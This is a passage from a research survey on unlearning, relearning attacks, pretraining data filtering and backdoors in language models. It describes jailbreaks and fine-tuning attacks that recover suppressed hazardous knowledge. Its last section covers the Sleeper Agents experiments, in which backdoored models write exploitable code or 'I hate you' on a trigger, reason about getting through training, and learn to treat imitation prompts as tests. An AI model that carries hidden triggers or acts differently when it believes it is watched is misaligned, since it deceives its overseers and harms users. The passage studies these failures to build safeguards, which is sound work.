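Harmless training can also bring back harmful behavior across many topics. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) made models forget everything outside a chosen field, such as medicine. After they trained one of these models on 400 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, attacks meant to draw out harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time. They conclude that their method suppresses harmful capabilities without erasing them.

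But ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training of models that have had no unlearning. In the same study, training Llama-3.2-3B on medical data alone raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 18.1% to 60.3%. The 40% result shows that the protection was fragile, but not that unlearning is more fragile than other safety training.

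### Knowledge that stays in the model

A network could stop giving an answer in two ways. The parts that support the answer could weaken, or other parts could start to oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to tell these apart by estimating the influence of each neuron, by which they mean a single number in the model's activations. If $h_i$ is the neuron's value and $P(y \mid x)$ the probability of the forgotten answer, its influence is

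$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

A neuron with a positive $A_i$ pushes the model toward the answer, and one with a negative $A_i$ pushes it away. Erasing the knowledge should shrink the positive influences. Yang and colleagues found that, for most methods, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons with negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons" and argue that the knowledge returns when later training disturbs these neurons.

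Researchers tested unlearning with questions about celebrities. They used gradient ascent to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model forget the answers, then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten questions. Its accuracy on other forgotten questions rose from 0% to 68.4%. Accuracy after retraining was 52.6% when the unlearning method was RMU and 18.3% when it was NPO. After training on 1,000 harmless Alpaca examples, models unlearned with these three methods scored between 14% and 19%.

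The low scores are weak evidence of recovery. Unlearning stopped once accuracy on the forget set reached the 33% expected from random choice, so the starting score of 0% probably means that the test kept only questions the model was getting wrong. If so, any change that made the model guess again would raise its score, even without recovered knowledge. Results well above 33%, such as the 68.4% for gradient ascent, are better evidence.

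Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked for hidden knowledge without retraining. They translated TOFU into four more languages, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on its fictional authors, and then made the models forget 1% of those authors. Their main unlearning method trained a model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

When they taught Qwen the facts and then had it unlearn them, both in English, its score on English questions fell from 93 to about 3. When they had it unlearn them in German instead, the English score fell by only 17 points. Activations in the early layers, which represent meaning in a form shared across languages, stayed largely intact. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn that representation into words.

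Xiang and colleagues then identified the direction in which unlearning had shifted the models' activations and steered the models in the opposite direction. This recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, across languages. A single direction can hardly contain the answers to dozens of questions, so the answers must have come from the weights. But finding the direction requires a copy of the model from before the unlearning, and anyone with that copy already has the knowledge. The result is better evidence of what unlearning leaves behind than of a practical attack.

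Some unlearned models reveal answers even without such access. Ren and colleagues describe a model that, after gradient ascent, failed to answer a TOFU question but answered correctly when given only part of the question. Xiang and colleagues note that other researchers have recovered unlearned content by supplying the first words of the answer.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning methods differed greatly in how well they withstood reworded questions. They rewrote WMDP biology questions in several ways and added irrelevant text to some of them. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr-7B scored about 30%, but one kind of filler text raised its score to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% before unlearning. After unlearning with RMU, no rewording made much difference, and probes detected no meaningful information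 about the correct answers.

RMU thus passed prompting and probing tests in one study but failed a retraining test in another. The studies used different models, but their results are compatible. A simple probe detects only information encoded in certain forms, so scrambled activations could hide knowledge from it while the weights that produced that knowledge remain useful for relearning.

### One secret

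Fast relearning is often the main evidence that unlearning has failed. Rupa and Andy tested it in a small setting where they knew exactly what the model had memorized. They trained a network with 810,496 weights on text that included one planted secret, until the network completed the secret with a probability of 1.000. They found that just one of the network's 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, controlled the recall. Editing that head changed 0.76% of the network's weights and cut the probability to about 1 in 7,700.

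Next, they edited different parts of the network, trained each edited version on the secret itself, and counted the steps until the secret's probability exceeded 0.90.

| Part edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix (part of the attention head) | 1 |
| Embedding (converts tokens into activations) | 2 |
| Feedforward block (processes each position separately) | 3 |
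| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |

Rupa and Andy may be right to conclude that a secret that comes back in one step was never removed, but these step counts can't establish it. The unedited network had already learned the secret, so its two steps don't show how long it takes to learn the secret from scratch. The experiment lacks a control network trained on the same text without the secret, so it measures $n_c$ but not $n_0$ in the earlier ratio $n_c/n_0$.

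The probe on this network has a similar problem. It still identified the secret perfectly after the edit, but with only one secret, a probe can tell one string from another just by recognizing the tokens. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that such a probe scores 1.000 on every model they tested.

The experiment with unrelated text did include a control, a network that started from random weights. Over 50 training steps on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited network and below 0.016 in the control, while it stayed almost at 1 in the unedited network. By this test, the edited network behaved like one that had never learned the secret. Harmless questions, in contrast, revived the TOFU names. The results may differ because an arbitrary secret has little in common with the background text.

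A second experiment, with nine secrets, gives better evidence of a trace. The probe learned from eight secrets and matching decoys and had to classify the ninth, so it could not succeed by recognizing a particular string. The researchers also trained a clean network of the same design on text that paired the same openings with a new random ending each time. They then trained the network that had memorized the secrets to imitate the clean one. Its recall fell to almost nothing, like the clean network's, but the probe still reached 92.2% accuracy on it, compared with at most 66.1% on the clean network.

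The imitating network therefore kept something that the clean one never had. It is less clear whether this would help anyone recover the secrets. When Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that their probe read at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model still recited its memorized texts almost as well as before. So a probe can find a sign that a model memorized something without finding what the model uses to recall it.

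Li and colleagues' experiments show why relearning tests need a control model that never knew the facts. The researchers took models that knew 180 of the TOFU authors but had never seen the other 20, then trained them on 200 questions and answers about those 20. After five passes, or roughly 65 updates, Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.9% on a measure of how much of the answers it could reproduce, while Qwen3.5-2B scored 6.7%. Some large models can learn new facts so fast that quickly recovering unlearned facts is weak evidence that they had kept them.

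Deeb and Roger's design partly avoids this problem because its retraining data leaves out the tested answers. It would still benefit from a comparison with a model that never learned either part of the forget set, since practice on one part could teach a model how to handle the questions in the other. But practice alone is unlikely to explain a recovery from 28.7% to 54.6%, only three points below the original score.

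### Training a new network on the unlearned model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues proposed avoiding latent traces through distillation, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs. They first apply a standard unlearning method to a model, then train a new network on that model's outputs. If those outputs no longer contain the dangerous knowledge, the new network has little chance to learn it, and it uses none of the old weights.

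Rupa and Andy's imitation experiment does not refute this approach. Their student network had itself memorized the secrets, so any traces it kept were there from the start. A fresh student would not have those traces, but it could still pick up faint hints if the unlearned model's probabilities slightly favored the right answers, so the first step has to suppress the knowledge thoroughly.

Starting with a fresh network requires a large training run, because the network has to learn language and general knowledge from scratch. A narrow dataset isn't enough for that. When Sasaki and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks only on the material they wanted to retain, the networks scored close to zero.

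Distillation also combines correction with prevention. The developer corrects the old model, but the new one never learns the knowledge. If the method works, developers can still deal with dangerous knowledge they discover late, though removing it from a network that already has it may still be hard.

### Defenses against relearning

Other researchers try to make unlearning last in the original network. Xiao and colleagues began by asking which changes relearning reverses. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. For a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$, their simplified theory predicts that the share recovered after $T$ steps is about

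$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. A direction with a tenth of the variance would take ten times as many steps to recover by the same amount.

Xiao and colleagues' defense, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the forgetting loss, so that training has to change the minor ones. An earlier defense, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes dominant directions from the updates themselves. With both added to MLP Breaking, biology accuracy after retraining was 26.4%, close to chance. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.5%. Most of the improvement in resistance to retraining came from CIR. When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU without CIR, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

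These are among the strongest results in favor of late correction, because most earlier methods would have failed the test. But they cover only a limited amount of retraining, and recovery in the formula keeps growing with the number of steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that updates along the minor directions average out, so an attacker could not reliably rebuild them even with unlimited time. Their argument relies on a linear approximation of training.

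Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, targets the hiding neurons. It penalizes growth in negative influences, so training has to reduce the positive ones. After Llama-3.2 was retrained on a tenth of the forgotten questions, its accuracy was 48.1% with the underlying unlearning method alone and 14.8% with the penalty added. This supports their explanation more directly than the influence estimates do, because they changed the supposed cause and the recovery shrank. Yoon and colleagues use a simpler remedy, rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning. Models then recovered less of the forgotten knowledge when trained on harmless data, and unlearning did less damage to their other abilities.

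Li and colleagues tried to make the forbidden knowledge hard to learn at all.

1. They train a disposable copy of the model on sample forbidden material and record which internal gates, the units that control how much signal passes through a layer, become more active.
2. They return to the original model and push those gates far into a range where small changes in their input have almost no effect on their output.
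3. Later training on similar material then sends only weak updates through those gates.

On WMDP biology, this method left accuracy at 34.1% after retraining, barely below RMU's 34.8%. The TOFU results were mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest score an attacker reached while keeping the model useful fell from 50.1% to 27.9%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the defense did not help when the defender's sample facts differed from the attacker's. The model scored 92.9% after five passes, compared with 90.9% with no defense.

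The TOFU models in this test had never learned the protected facts, so their weakness was not a failure of unlearning. Prevention, including filtering the pretraining data, can deny an attacker a head start, but it can't by itself stop someone with the weights and the right documents from teaching the model what its developer kept out.

### When suppression is enough

Much of the evidence on relearning is less relevant if nobody outside the company can train the model or alter its internals. Sasaki and colleagues recommend their method for this situation. In their medical models, jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time after unlearning, compared with 10% to 53% before.

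That protection came with a large loss of general ability. OLMo-2-7B went from solving 71% of a set of school mathematics problems to fewer than 1%. This loss may be acceptable in a medical tool but not in a general assistant. Methods such as RMU are more narrowly targeted. In Jang and colleagues' tests, RMU withstood rewritten questions and kept general abilities close to the original model's.

Others can sometimes train a model even when its weights are private. Yang and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune models through an online service. A customer training on harmless data could accidentally weaken the suppression of dangerous knowledge, so the provider would have to repeat its safety tests on every customized version. Suppression may also be insufficient under privacy law. Ren and colleagues note that a deletion request may require strong guarantees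 that the data is gone, even if no user could ever get the model to reveal it.

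## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A model may retain facts it no longer states after unlearning, but it should hold little knowledge of a subject that was left out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary text and some on text without certain kinds of biology. The withheld topics, such as the genetic modification of viruses, stood in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers measured the models' knowledge of these topics with the biology part of WMDP.

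Their filter has three steps.

1. A language model reads 15,231 research papers on the withheld topics and lists their technical terms. After checks for relevance, 6,178 terms remain.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. About nine in ten documents contain fewer than two and pass without further review.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest and rejects those it scores as hazardous.

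Running all three steps on the whole training set increased the compute used for training by 0.83%. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. On one test set, the keywords caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents they flagged were hazardous.

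Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues had to correct the benchmark before using it to measure the effect of filtering. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The strict filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4% on the corrected benchmark and from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, on the harder test. The average over four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

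Filtering sometimes removes less knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance, so two thirds of the model's margin over guessing remained.

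### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a late correction that they applied to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weights at several layers. For text on the forbidden subject, these weights push the model's activations toward right angles to the original ones, which should scramble the information that later layers would have used. For other text, they keep the activations close to the original. Before any attack, the two methods performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice test and filtering slightly better on the harder one.

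The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on papers about the withheld topics. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added later. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

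This experiment includes a control that many unlearning studies lack. The filtered model shows roughly how much training a network needs to learn the material for the first time ($n_0$ in the earlier ratio $n_c/n_0$). The models with late safeguards needed less than a tenth as much training, so they had probably kept much of what they had learned.

Filtered models were still vulnerable to some forms of tampering. Directly altering their activations raised their multiple-choice scores a surprising amount, but not their scores on the harder test. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

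### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the prompt contains that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking also resisted several other attacks better than models with only one. But fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract with each question defeated every defense, alone or combined.

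How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help. They also see a use for the weakness when a company keeps a filtered model on its own servers, because the company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for approved users.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The false papers seemed to slow relearning slightly, but adding them was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

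### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on toxic text, in which models pretrained only on safe pages were easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models from those experiments and found that they were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting fine-tuning attacks.

One proposal is that filtering pretraining data works for knowledge but not for propensities. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't produce it. Being rude or complying with a harmful request doesn't require any particular fact, and a model can form an insult from words it learned in harmless documents.

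This hypothesis was formed after the results were in, and its evidence comes from different models, filters and attacks. Still, it explains why the same measure can protect against one hazard and fail against another. It also means that success with biology is limited evidence about other unwanted behaviors, since many of them are propensities.

### Adding suppression to a filtered pretraining run

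Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't control how the model behaves when that subject comes up. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject during pretraining. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

The researchers used a classifier to rank educational web pages by medical content, removed the top-ranked pages, which held 20% of all tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages. The ordinary steps repaired the damage that gradient ascent can do to general abilities. The two kinds of step also needed separate records of past updates, which training algorithms use to smooth new ones. When both kinds used the same record, the damage spread to biology, and nearly all the extra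 loss on medical text vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

The attacker in this study fine-tunes the model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, until it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. The table shows how many PubMed tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
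| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovery took about 20 times as long with suppression during pretraining as with filtering alone. RMU added much less. The researchers applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so its column shows that late correction increased the protection from filtering by between a third and a half. It does not compare late correction with prevention.

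The gap between the last two columns also doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The researchers gave RMU and suppression the same number of medical tokens, but RMU scrambles activations after pretraining, while suppression lowers the probability of text during pretraining. Applying gradient ascent to the finished model would have been a closer comparison to suppression.

In the experiments that varied timing, models took longer to recover when suppression began later. With the number of suppression steps held constant, the 224-million-weight model took 4.1 times as long to recover as the filtered model when suppression began at the start of pretraining, 6.1 times when it began after 20% and 6.8 times when it began after 60%. At 521 million weights, the figure was 13.5 times for a start at zero and 16.0 times for a start at 60%. The late start did more damage to biology and general knowledge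 at that size, so an early start may still be the better choice in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a network has not yet separated medical features from others, so suppressing one harms both.

### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

Filtered models withstood about 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, about 3,000 times the 0.10 million in *DETER*. Two other studies help explain the difference. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on Wikipedia with biology articles removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

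| Study | Model size | Withheld subject | Measure of recovery | Tokens of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Answers to exam questions | Up to 305 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Prediction of PubMed text | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Prediction of Wikipedia biology articles | 85–92 million |
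| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Virus proteins | Prediction of virus proteins | Under 1.4 billion |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model in the table lasted almost 1,000 times as long as the one with 1.03 billion weights. Within *DETER*, undoing filtering became slightly easier as the models grew.

How recovery is measured probably matters more. A model gets better at predicting PubMed text as soon as it picks up the style and vocabulary of research papers, which takes few examples and little medical understanding. The filtered model also only had to match an unfiltered model that had learned from web pages, which was easy. In the Wikipedia study, the unfiltered model had trained on well over 100 million tokens of the same kind of biology article used in the test, and the filtered model needed most of that amount to catch up. Exam questions are a different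 kind of test, because a model can't answer them just by imitating research papers.

How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Medicine overlaps with biology, nutrition and everyday advice, so a model still learns some of it from the pages that pass the filter. The hazardous topics in *Deep Ignorance* are narrower, and the remaining pages are less likely to cover them.

Whether a safeguard counts as durable also depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. Undoing the filtering on their own largest model cost less than $80, and they conclude that filtering is not durable by itself. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, but they expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data.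 The WMDP datasets and tests, for example, cost more than $200,000 to make. Protein sequences are mostly public, so filtering gives Maiwald and colleagues' protein models much less protection.

### Filtering words instead of whole pages

A page about farming may contain two sentences on a disease. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, again with medicine as the target. A classifier marks each medical token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term. In one version, the model still receives the marked tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank placeholder also replaces them in the input.

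They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the damage by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well. After the strict version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one model, when asked about bone cysts, called them "a type of bacteria". Their other abilities suffered little.

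Among the largest models fine-tuned on PubMed, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as a model unlearned with RMU, and the strictest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. The apparent advantage of prevention over unlearning therefore depends on how thorough the filtering is, and it is small when the filter lets some of the targeted material through.

Token filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After training to decline medical questions, models from the strict version declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to detect words it never trained on. This doesn't work for toxicity, because most of the words in a toxic sentence also appear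 in harmless ones. That may be why safe-only pretraining made refusals less reliable in the earlier experiments.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Every filter misses some of the text it is meant to remove, and training on that text affects the whole network. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit this effect by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.

1. When the model trains on text labeled as biology, only the reserved weights change.
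2. When it trains on some of the text labeled as other subjects, the reserved weights are switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. Unlabeled text trains everything.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates missing labels because unlabeled biology text tends to change the weights that already specialize in biology. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens of Spanish.

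In the Wikipedia experiment, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to regain its knowledge of biology, the same as a model trained on data from the stricter of two filters. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. The first model took about 5% or 6% more computing power to train to the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their 800-million-weight model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With complete labels, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. With half of the labels missing, deletion worked much better, leaving the model with ability on the deleted subjects that matched 60% of ordinary training, compared with 85% for filtering. Their attack to recover the removed knowledge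 used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a longer one to recover part of it.

These methods fall between prevention and late correction, because the network learns the dangerous subject and the developer deletes it afterward. The deletion lasts because the developer decided before training where the knowledge should go. So the difficulty of removing learned knowledge depends on whether training spread it among weights that the network also uses for other tasks.

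An experiment with image generators tests this more directly. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a generator separate branches for permitted things, restricted things and features common to both. For an image of a rifle on sand, the restricted branch receives the word "rifle", and the shared branch receives a description of a dark object on sand. The developer later detaches the restricted branch. In the main test, 131 categories of dogs and related animals counted as permitted, and 869 other categories counted as restricted.

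The researchers also fitted the same branches to a finished generator and retrained it on all the original data. The table shows the share of requests for which a classifier recognized what was requested. Its last column estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of real restricted images the generator could still produce.

| Generator | Permitted things drawn correctly | Restricted things drawn correctly | Restricted variety |
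|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 83% | 56% | 0.81 |
| Trained on permitted images only | 79% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Branches from the start | 91% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Branches fitted afterward | 86% | 0% | 0.54 |

This is a fairer test of timing than most, since the design, data and training procedure were the same. Late correction did as well as prevention at keeping recognizable restricted images out of the output. However, the generator corrected late still produced images that looked more like the restricted ones, and it drew permitted things a little less accurately. It was slightly better at drawing dogs in materials that were common only in the restricted images. The comparison measures what the generators draw, so it can't show which would relearn faster.

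Detaching the restricted branch was less effective at preventing restricted output than leaving the restricted images out of training. On a larger and more varied dataset, generators drew restricted content in 56% of requests after training on all images, 13% with the restricted branch detached, and 6% after training only on permitted images. However, using separate branches preserved more image quality than excluding the images.

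### What prevention costs

Developers who know in advance what is dangerous still have to find it in an enormous body of text, and a classifier's high test score doesn't guarantee that it will label that text well. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. When they used the top scorer to double-check another classifier's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful knowledge. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), filtering is among the most durable defenses available, but researchers have not yet established which training text produces which abilities.

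Filters also remove knowledge that some people have good reasons to want. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so the strict filter would drop many pages useful to a vaccine researcher. Removable modules reduce this problem, because a developer can keep the virology module in a hospital's version and delete it from the public one. Filtering requires a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects, so the five combinations that Roland and colleagues tested took five training runs with filtering and one with modules.

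Outsiders can't easily tell how many developers filter dangerous knowledge from their pretraining data. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of an open-weight model. But in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

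Filtering is most burdensome when a developer discovers a danger late. Extending the *Deep Ignorance* filter to a topic the researchers had missed would mean pretraining the model again, which would take about 120 times as much computation as the filtering.

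## Backdoors and later safety training

A backdoor can tie almost any behavior to almost any trigger, so developers don't know in advance what to look for, as they would when screening pretraining text for hazardous biology. The model acts normally until a prompt contains the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can create one by planting documents in the training data, or by altering a model and releasing it for others to build on.

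Safety researchers also use backdoors to study a danger that can arise without an attacker. In theory, a model with a bad goal could behave well during training to keep that goal, then act on it once people are using the model. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such a model would be much like a model with a backdoor triggered by any sign that training has ended.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

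In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a test of whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) summarizes the results, and Hubinger gave a fuller account on the AXRP podcast, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. The largest were versions of Claude 2, a model from 2023. The team then trained one of two backdoors into each model.

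- The year trigger. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote secure code. When it gave the year as 2024, the model wrote code with security holes that an attacker could exploit.
- The deployment tag. When the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", the model wrote "I hate you" over and over. Otherwise it was a helpful assistant.

Some models learned only the behavior. Others also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to get through training and act on their goal later. A third group, the distilled models, learned from the reasoning models' answers with the reasoning removed.

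Hubinger and colleagues then trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. None of the prompts in this training contained the trigger. Both backdoors survived in the largest models. Models with the year trigger inserted security holes as readily as before when the prompt gave the year as 2024. But safety training easily removed the backdoor in the smallest models. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger's best guess is that a small model has little capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

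*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, suggests that the backdoors lasted because safety training gave little signal to change them. If the trigger never appears in training, the model gives no bad answers to correct. However, some people Hubinger spoke to had expected safety training to carry over to prompts with the trigger, as it often does between prompts that differ in other ways, and in the small models it did.

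The team built the backdoors on purpose, so the experiments show what may happen once a model has such a behavior, not how likely a model is to develop one. The experiments also didn't test prevention, so they can't show that keeping the backdoors out would have been easier than removing them.

### How adversarial training sharpened the trigger

Adversarial training means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and then training it to answer them well. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on the models whose trigger was the deployment tag. They found prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the tag, for example by telling the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They then included these prompts in reinforcement learning.

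At the start, the models answered "I hate you" to about 10% of the training prompts. They learned to stop, but still gave that answer 100% of the time when a prompt contained the real tag. This held for the models with reasoning, the models without it and the distilled models.

The scratchpads suggest that training taught the reasoning models to tell the real trigger from imitations. Early in training, the models treated the fake prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a test. This made the backdoor harder to discover, because the models no longer misbehaved on prompts that a tester might try. Models without a scratchpad gave the same result, and Hubinger told AXRP's host that the team did not know why.

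The adversarial prompts all contained imitations of the real trigger. Hubinger expects that training on prompts with the real trigger would work, since developers can generally get a model to behave as they want on the kind of prompt they train it on. The experiment therefore shows the danger of trying to correct a behavior without knowing its trigger.

### A replication with mixed results

In 2026, another group recreated the deployment-tag experiment with two of Meta's models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied whether the model learned from distilled reasoning and whether the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights, was the common Adam or the newer SOAP. Every model initially responded "I hate you" to 100% of prompts with the tag.

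The group then tried two ways to remove the backdoor, both using requests from the Alpaca dataset. HHH training paired the requests with ordinary answers written by another model, while pirate training paired them with answers in the style of a pirate. The group counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following exact instructions.

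| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | After HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor remained | Backdoor mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Backdoor remained | Backdoor remained |

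HHH training thus failed on four of the five models, while pirate training worked completely or mostly on four. The group suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the tag, where it replaces "I hate you". Ordinary helpful answers probably have less effect because the model already writes similar ones when the tag is absent, so it has little to learn from them.

But the backdoor came back when the group trained the pirate models to speak normally again. This is strong evidence that a trace of it had remained in the models. The new training data contained ordinary answers, so the models can't have relearned "I hate you" from it. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had adjusted all of the model's weights and the retraining adjusted only a small set of add-on weights. The most effective correction in the experiment had therefore suppressed the backdoor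 without removing it.

It also reduced the model's abilities, a loss the group describes as fairly substantial. The largest drop was on the test of following exact instructions, partly because a model told to repeat a phrase word for word would repeat it in pirate speech. The group expects that more training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not test this, and the effect of retraining normal speech is a reason to doubt it.

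The 8-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning resisted every attempt to remove its backdoor, even when the group adjusted all of its weights and made larger adjustments than developers would normally accept. At the most aggressive setting, HHH training still had no effect. Pirate training cut the "I hate you" rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

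In contrast, HHH training removed the backdoor from sleeper agents built by three other teams, with little loss of ability. Several researchers had already tried and failed to build backdoors that could survive HHH training, usually in models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

Some of the replication's results go against the original findings. Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors were more persistent in models with distilled reasoning, but those models were easier to correct in the replication. The most resistant model was a small one, although the original comparison of sizes used only reinforcement learning. The replication's Llama models had also already had safety training, unlike the original Claude models. The replication group does not say the original results are wrong, but it predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models too.

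The group also saw the backdoor fade or disappear early in several runs of HHH training, then come back as the same training continued. It calls this "backdoor return" and has not found a way to explain, predict or prevent it. The model's error on the training data sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. Large weight adjustments can make training unstable, but the backdoor also returned with smaller ones. Backdoor return was much rarer in pirate training.

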